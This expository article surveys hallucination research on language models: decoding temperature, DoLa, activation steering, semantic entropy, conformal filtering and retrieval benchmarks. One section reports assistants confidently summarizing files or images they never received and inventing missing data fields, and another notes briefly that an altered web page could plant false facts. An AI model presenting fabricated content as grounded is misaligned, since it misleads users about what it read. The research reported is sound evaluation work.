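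Gains and losses can largely cancel over a full set of questions. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.3 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sampling scored 1.0 point higher on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (95% interval −1.5 to +3.5). It scored 0.6 points higher on 500 trivia questions and 0.2 points lower on 500 questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark.

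Results are similar in tests of faithfulness, where models answer from a text they are given. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity between most models' answers and the reference answers changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

A much larger test casts doubt on the common advice to set the temperature to zero for factual work. Roig (2026, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*) tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on invented documents whose contents were known exactly. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Some questions were about people or things not in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. On these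 questions, a temperature above zero did best in 48 of the 90 combinations.

The count doesn't establish Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. Zero was one of four settings, so if temperature had no effect, it would come first in about a quarter of the combinations, but it came first in 47%. The effects were also small. With the shortest documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points of accuracy, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

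The clearest drawback of a zero temperature in Roig's data is endless repetition, which appears mostly with long documents. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its answers at a temperature of 0 and 2% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7, with 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, greedy decoding keeps producing it, whereas sampling an occasional unlikely token can break the loop.

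Post-training may be one reason temperature now matters so little. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The pretrained models gave between 38 and 104 of these, and the chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. When one answer has nearly all the probability, sampling and greedy decoding usually give the same answer.

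Huang and colleagues then sampled each of these questions ten more times, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The chat models kept repeating the same false name in 68.4% of their confident errors. The settings explain part of this, because a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of 0.9 or more. An answer made entirely of such tokens is therefore the same in every sample. Still, a stricter sampling rule can't correct these errors, because the wrong token is already ranked first.

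### DoLa

A method can correct an error of that kind only by changing how the tokens are ranked. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to do this by comparing a model's early and late layers. They argued that early layers mostly supply what fits the grammar and the topic, and that later layers add facts. A token whose probability rises sharply from the early layers to the late ones may therefore be the factual one.

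For each new token, DoLa does the following:

1. It applies the model's output matrix and softmax to the hidden states of several earlier layers, as if each were the last. This gives every layer its own next-token probabilities.
2. It picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.
3. It drops every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, which is the min-p rule with a fraction of 0.1.
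4. It scores each remaining token by log(final probability / early probability) and applies softmax to the scores.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, though Seattle is better known. Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 45% and Olympia 35%, the early layer gives them 40% and 5%, and both layers give two other cities 10% each. Dividing each city's final probability by its early one gives 1.125 for Seattle, 7 for Olympia and 1 for each of the others. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so the new probabilities are proportional to these ratios, which gives Olympia 69% and Seattle 11%.

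On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in first-generation LLaMA models. Informativeness is measured too because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
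| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

The largest gain, for the 33B model, came from declining fewer questions, even though the share of truthful answers fell by 6 points. DoLa also tended to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition.

The gains have mostly not carried over to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using multiple-choice questions. It also found that the original multiple-choice scores left out the final softmax, so an answer could be favoured or penalized because of its length. On one of these scores, the share of probability that a model gives to the true options, Chuang and colleagues had reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 for LLaMA 7B. With the softmax included,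 it rose only to 0.52. Pythia 6.9B also improved, from 0.37 to 0.52, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.49 and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa's assumption about layers is wrong. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. If Seattle and Olympia both had a tenth of their final probability in the early layer, both ratios would be 10 and DoLa would rate the two cities equally. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B, where confident true answers and confident false ones settled in the last 15% of the layers along nearly identical paths. Late layers evidently add false associations as well as facts. For a birthday the model never learned, they have no fact to add, and the ratios would reflect chance differences in the early layer's probabilities.

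Sun's own version of DoLa, tested on 200 TruthfulQA questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 1 point below greedy decoding even with the best of seven layer choices, though a difference that small could be chance. Huang and colleagues tested five defences that need no retraining, including DoLa, and none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

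Researchers are still developing the idea. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a variant that extrapolates the probabilities beyond the last layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose the early layer. Choosing layers better won't help much if right and wrong answers appear at the same layer.

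### Steering the hidden states

DoLa can use only what shows up as token probabilities, but hidden states contain more than that. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for a signal of truth in LLaMA 7B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They then strengthened the signal while the model wrote:

1. They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and recorded what each attention head computed at the last token of each pair.
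2. For each head, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. The best head was right 83% of the time on pairs it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.
3. They selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers.
4. For every token the model generated, they shifted each selected head's output x to x + ασθ. Here θ is the direction that separates true from false answers, σ is how widely the head's outputs vary along it, and α sets the strength.

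This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a chat version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues derived the directions from the same benchmark and report smaller improvements on three others. They also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, so a developer has to choose α according to how much a false answer matters.

Li and colleagues report that a classifier could recognize true answers 40 percentage points more often than LLaMA 7B produced them. They take this gap as evidence that the model has information it doesn't use. Some of the gap is probably real, but the comparison overstates it because the classifier would be right half the time by guessing. Steering can help when a model has stored both a misconception and its correction. If the model hasn't stored a person's birthday, a shift toward truth can at best produce "I have no comment", much as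 Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature made Gemma decline to answer.

When Sun retested inference-time intervention on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its best setting scored 2 points below greedy decoding. The test had only 100 questions, and Sun rewrote the code from scratch, so the result doesn't show that the method is harmful. Before the intervention, 58% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, a much higher starting level than Alpaca's, though measured differently.

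The scores depend on which model judges the answers. Sun had three language models judge the same greedy answers to all 817 questions. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 61% of them, a Qwen model 51% and GPT-6 Astra 39%. The 22-point gap between the highest and lowest of these is larger than any gain Chuang and colleagues reported for DoLa in the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

Newer steering methods try to shift hidden states only when needed. Cherukuri and Varshney scale the shift by how close a hidden state is to the region of false answers, and report fewer hallucinations. But they also found that, for summaries, this region overlaps heavily with the region of true answers, which suggests a limit to the method.

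All of these methods need access to a model's internals. Anyone can run DoLa or inference-time intervention on a model with downloadable weights. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only its text, so only the provider could apply these methods to it.

### Reasoning models and fixed settings

Some providers don't let customers change the temperature. OpenAI's first reasoning models accepted only a temperature of 1. The recommended settings for open reasoning models also tend to be far from greedy decoding. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists a temperature of 1 for the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models, with a top-p of 0.95 for the first two. One reason may be that greedy decoding has many chances to fall into a loop during a long chain of reasoning.

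Pan and colleagues tested whether this randomness damages recall. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model gets full credit if it gives every documented answer and no wrong one, and fails if it gives any wrong answer or none of the documented ones. Four open models answered without search at temperatures of 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged.

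| Model | Full credit, temperature 1 | Full credit, temperature 0 | Failed, temperature 1 | Failed, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

The share with full credit changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, well within what chance could produce. Three of the models failed slightly less often at a temperature of 0, and Gemma failed slightly more often. A customer who can't lower the temperature of a reasoning model probably loses little accuracy on questions like these, though the test didn't cover commercial models.

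Model size and the number of supporting web documents mattered far more. The share with full credit rose from 1.7% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 32.3% for the largest. It was also about 15 points higher for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of web documents that supported the less common answer. The link with web documents is a correlation, but it fits the evidence that models recall facts better when their training text repeats them.

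Reasoning before the answer can also change accuracy more than the rule for drawing tokens does. When Sun asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think step by step, its score rose by 12 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions and by 5.6 points on the trivia questions. Only one judge scored the TruthfulQA answers, because they no longer existed when Sun added the other judges. Another judge might not have found the same gain. A related method, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer, gained 3.1 points with the original judge but lost 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra.

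## Comparing repeated answers to find guesses

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for the same man's birthday. Someone who saw only "3 July" would have had no reason to doubt it, but the disagreement is a reason to distrust all three dates. The randomness that stricter decoding rules try to remove can therefore help reveal guesses, because a model tends to repeat its answer when it has learned a fact and change it when it hasn't.

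### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer.
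3. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.
4. Abstain, or warn the user, if the entropy is above a threshold.

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of sampled answers that fall into group c. Another version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

| Question | Ten answers, by group | Semantic entropy |
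|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 10 | 0 |
| Capital of France, with one slip | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Unknown birthday | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.50 |
| Unknown birthday, all dates different | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |
| Capital of Australia, "Sydney" each time | 10 | 0 |

In the third row, each group of three adds 0.36 to the entropy, the group of two adds 0.32 and each single answer adds 0.23. With a threshold of 0.6, the program would accept a split of 8 to 2 (entropy 0.50) and reject a split of 7 to 3 (0.61).

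The grouping can separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The judge put these in separate groups, and the program flagged a correct answer as a guess.

They tested six open chat models on 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 on the detection score used earlier for hidden states, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687, and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true scored 0.698.

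Biographies require an extra step, because a model that rewrites a sentence may write about the person's career instead of their family even when it is sure of both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy calculated from these answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

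SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, also samples extra responses. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the method marks a sentence as a likely hallucination if the other responses disagree with it. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses the same check to decide when to abstain. The model answers once at temperature 0 and several more times at temperature 1, and the program returns the first answer only if at least half of the others support it.

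Extra samples make this kind of rule more accurate. Suppose the first answer is a wrong date that the model gives 30% of the time. One further answer will match it 30% of the time, but at least five of ten further answers will match it only 15% of the time. If the first answer is right and the model gives it 70% of the time, the chance of keeping it rises from 70% to 95% with ten further answers instead of one.

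### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy still works fairly well on small recent models. These are its detection scores in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026):

| Model | Trivia | Life sciences | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Results on a large commercial model are much worse. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of 30 to 200 questions, and semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62.

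The grouping method is probably partly at fault. It turned each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of having a model judge their meaning. "December 15, 2022" and "December 15, 2021" look nearly the same this way. A related measure that uses the degree of similarity, without sorting answers into groups, scored 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques, where semantic entropy scored 0.50. So the cheque answers did vary, and the grouping hid it. But on finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, the related measure scored only 0.54. Either GPT-5.4 repeated its wrong answers there, or the lists of numbers don't distinguish one year from another.

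Combining disagreement between answers with other signals may help. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595 and checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. A detector with 31 signals, including semantic entropy, scored 0.825 in its best run.

Disagreement does still catch many errors in leading models, as the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA showed.

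### Cheaper warning signs

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and grouping them takes more. One option that needs less compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict whether the model's answers would disagree, without sampling them. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, this probe scored 0.72 on trivia with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. The gap was smaller on the life-science and medical questions.

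Customers who can't read a model's hidden states can ask it how sure it is, but its answer means little unless training has rewarded honest confidence. In a variant called P(True), the user asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested takes extra compute because it also samples alternative answers and includes them in the prompt. P(True) improved with model size, so it may do better on today's models than its result of 0.698 suggests.

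Token probabilities can reveal a guess even before the program draws any answers. If a model has no information about a birthday and has to begin with the month, it gives each month a probability of about 1/12, so the entropy of that first token is ln 12, or 2.48. If "Paris" has a probability of 97% and one other token has the remaining 3%, the entropy is about 0.13. The signal is less clear when the answer can start in many ways, such as "He was born" or "His birthday", because the entropy then also reflects the choice of wording.

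The tokens that help detect wrong answers aren't always the first ones. Pawar and colleagues found that wrong answers to the finance and law questions had higher entropy than right ones at most positions. On questions that combine several facts, the gap appeared only later in the answer. On a reading-comprehension test, the early tokens of wrong answers had lower entropy than those of right ones.

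Some providers also return too few token probabilities for these methods. GPT-5.4 returned the probability of only one candidate for each token, so Pawar and colleagues couldn't compute entropy over the alternatives. Their token-based score therefore measured only how much the model's average confidence varied across the ten answers. It still beat semantic entropy on all seven question sets, but it didn't save computation because it needed the same ten samples.

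*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. A developer who set a probability threshold in one mode and used it in the other would discard the better answers.

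### Deleting claims until an error rate is met

A developer cannot tell from these scores alone how many errors a given threshold will let through. Conformal methods use checked examples to set the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal methods to language models in 2024, in a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest.

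Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claim. The developer collects 99 questions, has the model answer them, and has people check every claim. Each claim also gets a score, such as the share of ten other answers to the same question that support it. For each answer, let r be the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. If the developer keeps only claims that score above a threshold t, the remaining text contains no false claim exactly when t is at least r. The developer sorts the 99 values of r and uses the 90th smallest as t.

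A new question has its own unknown r. If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 questions are equally likely, its r is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than t. In general, with n checked questions and a tolerated error rate α, t is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value of r, and

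P(the shortened answer to a new question contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over questions and possible sets of checked examples, so it doesn't apply to each question separately. If 80% of the questions are about capitals and 20% about birthdays, the system could get every capital right and half of the birthdays wrong and still meet the 90% target. Someone who asked only about birthdays would get a false answer half the time. The guarantee wouldn't cover this person, because their mix of questions differs from the mix in the checked examples.

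The guarantee can hold even when the system is useless, because an answer with every claim deleted counts as free of errors. If ten or more of the 99 checked answers contain a false claim that all ten fresh answers support, the threshold becomes 1, and the program deletes every claim because none can score above 1.

### Errors that come back every time

If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times, its answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as if it gave the correct answer "Paris" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to detect such consistent errors, which a model may learn from false training text.

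*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several methods detect such errors. It counted a wrong answer as repeated if it matched all 15 further samples in meaning. The table gives the range of detection scores across four open models and two question sets.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
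| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from its definition. A repeated error has an entropy of about zero, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and any right answer that varies a little is rated more likely to be wrong. The probes did better, which suggests that hidden states contain some trace of these errors. Probing a second model's hidden states as it processed the same answer helped further.

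Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. If that trend continues, comparing samples will catch a falling share of errors.

Estimates of how common repeated errors are depend heavily on how researchers count them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. With the looser grouping that Pawar and colleagues used, the share was 39% on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. On SimpleQA, three of the four models repeated about a third of their errors in a second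 answer, which falls between these figures.

Agreement between samples is also a poor guide to whether a model's high-confidence answers are right. *The Alignment Paradox* tested it on answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. It scored 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen 8B, barely better than chance, while the entropy of the model's final token probabilities scored 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has 95% of the probability, how the model distributes the other 5% apparently gives some information about whether the answer is right.

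Written reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, asking each question eight times, and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Switching reasoning on raised this probability for all ten combinations of model and question set, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on the mathematics test MATH-500. Each model had the same weights with reasoning on and off, so differences in training can't explain the change.

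But the models were also wrong less often when they reasoned. The share of questions on which they got fewer than half of the eight samples right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user is therefore better off with reasoning on, even though agreement between the answers is then a weaker sign that they are right. Althoubi also cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of difficult science questions even though more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough, because students submitted the runs for a course and didn't record the exact model versions.

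### Whether different models share mistakes

Asking a second model should help if the two models make different mistakes. They will almost certainly give different dates for an unrecorded birthday, since two models that guess evenly among 365 dates would agree only once in 365 tries. They are more likely to share a popular misconception, because it may appear in both models' training text.

Measurements of how often different models make the same errors seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the repeated errors made by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were also repeated errors for Llama 3.1 70B. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

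The 87% covers only models that have already failed, whereas the 9.6% also reflects how often the second model avoids the error. The legal test was also multiple choice, which leaves few ways to be wrong. With three wrong options, two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Someone who wants to check one model's answer with another needs a figure like the 9.6%, but that figure comes from a single pair of models, and the second was much larger.

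On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively have the answer but voting can't recover it. That may give the models too much credit, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing independently would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

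*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at far more models, including 349 from one public leaderboard, and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both failed. More accurate models also had more errors in common. The best model for checking an answer is probably a strong one from a different developer, but even its errors may become less independent as models improve.

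### Full Fact's daily questions

Chatbot users rarely ask the same question ten times in a row, but different people ask it on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, which gives about 70 answers per question from each chatbot. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's first report on the project, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the project tested five models.

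Full Fact's staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria, including consistency and transparency. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and across different wordings. Transparency includes whether a chatbot admits uncertainty and names good sources.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones. Their answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. The report's subtitle nevertheless describes chatbots as having "a confidence problem", and a user who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer would be different the next day. A change between days is also harder to interpret than a difference among ten samples drawn at once, because the developer may have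 updated the model or a web search may have returned different pages.

Some of the other faults could easily pass a consistency check. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could give the same outdated figure on all 70 days. Full Fact compared the chatbots' answers with its own benchmark answers to catch such errors.

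## Giving the model sources, tools and checkers

Full Fact's staff could spot an outdated figure because they had looked up the current one. A chatbot can look things up too if its developers connect it to a search engine, and this works very well for questions with short answers. GPT-5 got only about half of the SimpleQA questions right from memory, but *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 95.1% with web search and written reasoning. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are probably faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

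Longer answers are less reliable. When Fan and colleagues asked for detailed answers with citations, the best model they tested failed about 30% of the time, even with search switched on.

### From a question to a cited answer

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For the birthday of a little-known man, it works like this:

1. The model writes a search query, such as the man's name and "date of birth".
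2. A search program fetches pages or shorter passages that match the query.
3. The application adds these passages to the prompt, and the sampling loop runs as usual.
4. The model writes an answer with a link to the passage it relied on.

For the web, an ordinary search engine can do the fetching. For a company's own files, developers often cut the files into passages and have a network turn each passage into a list of numbers. The program does the same with the query q and returns the passages d with the highest similarity:

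similarity(q, d) = q · d / (|q| |d|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

The model still samples in the same way, but if the prompt contains "born 12 October 1980", the probability of "October" might rise from 1/12 to nearly 1. The model only needs to copy the date from the prompt, which is much easier than learning it in training.

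Many chatbots also decide whether to search. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions and found that the models declined to answer more often about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. A model that searches only when it detects that it lacks information may therefore fail to search for a name it only partly recognizes, which is when a search is most needed.

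The search program returns the passage most similar to the question even if no page gives the birthday. That passage may well be about another man with the same name.

The page can also be wrong, and a model that reads it faithfully will repeat the error. Thousands of pages name the capital of France, so one bad page does little damage. But an obscure man's birthday may appear on only one page, and someone could make chatbots give a false date by writing or altering that page.

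### When the source isn't there

Sometimes the model has no source at all. File uploads can fail without warning, according to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, October 2026), an essay that the blog that published it credits to Claude. A PDF may be a scan with no text in it, a link may lead to a login page, or the software may cut off a long file. The model then gets only a request to summarize "the attached report" and perhaps a file name, which is enough for it to generate a summary of a typical report.

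OpenAI tested something close to this by removing the images from prompts that asked about them. According to Hetzscholdt, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. That is a big improvement, though 9% is still a lot for someone who uploads documents all day. People often ask for a summary to avoid reading the document, so they are unlikely to notice if the summary has nothing to do with it.

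This fault is easier to fix than most because the software can check what the model received, even if the model can't. The software could display the number of pages and words the model received next to the answer. It could also make the model quote the file, then search the file for the quoted words.

A file can also arrive intact but lack the answer. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this in September 2026 with pairs of web pages that differed by one row. For example, one page gave a product's current price and the other left it out. Both showed a decoy, such as an old price. The test counted how often a model filled in the missing field anyway.

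| Model | Invented, with "Do not guess" | Invented, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 19 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| All 16 models | 20.2% | 70.7% |

The instruction to use "null" for anything not on the page, and not to guess, removed most of the inventions. It isn't clear whether the second run dropped the whole instruction or only the words "Do not guess". If it dropped the whole instruction, the prompt also no longer allowed blank fields, which may explain part of the effect. Each model had only one run, so the exact ranking means little. Still, such a large change from one line in a prompt suggests that many models can detect when a page lacks the answer but invent one by default. Three commercial extraction services also received the instruction, and one, Firecrawl, still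 invented 24 of 36 fields.

Long documents give similar results. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models 204 questions about figures that weren't in the document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing a figure 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but Dilmegani lists it as "agentic", so it may have had tools for going through the document that the others lacked.

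### Reading a page correctly

Even when the right page is in the prompt, the model can misread it. The usual test is to have the model summarize a passage and then check the summary against it. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has published a leaderboard of such results since 2023. It later replaced its test set with a larger, harder one.

The checking is itself difficult. Vectara originally used a trained classifier to detect unfaithful summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a replacement called FaithJudge, in which a language model judges each output using examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Besides summaries, FaithJudge covers answers to questions and texts written from tables of data.

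Memory, searching and reading can each improve without the others, so it helps to score them separately. Google's FACTS benchmark does this, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes from the results that search tools help. The article also notes that Google's own model ranked first, although Google kept some of the questions private and accepts models from other companies.

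How much search helps depends on the subject. On two OpenAI charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking has these rates:

| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 3.7% | 1.0% |

These results are excellent, but most questions in tests like LongFact are about topics that the web covers thoroughly. The model had already learned most of the facts, so search had few errors to correct.

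### HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on harder material, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

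To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each field other than programming. They took up to five claims from each answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. For each claim, a judging program goes through these steps:

1. It searches the web, up to five times, until it has enough evidence.
2. It opens the most promising sources in full, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant parts.
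3. It decides whether the cited work exists and the citation describes it correctly.
4. It decides whether the work supports the claim.

A claim that fails on either point counts as a hallucination. This includes true claims with the wrong source, so the rates don't measure the share of statements that are false. In programming, where models rarely cite anything, Fan and colleagues instead counted answers that contained an invented package, function or option.

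The table gives hallucination rates in per cent, without search and then with it.

| Field | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search clearly helped on research and medicine. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. Without search, the other models' rates ranged from 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano.

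For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted the two ways of failing separately.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

With search, most of the bad references disappeared. The remaining failures were mainly real papers cited for claims they don't support. Opus failed on 29.6% of its claims, but only 7.0% of all its claims had a faulty reference, so at least three quarters of its failures cited a real and correctly described work. For GPT-5.2, the share was at least 87%.

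In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, with the right authors and year. But the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A reader who clicks the link finds a real paper on the right subject and will probably check no further.

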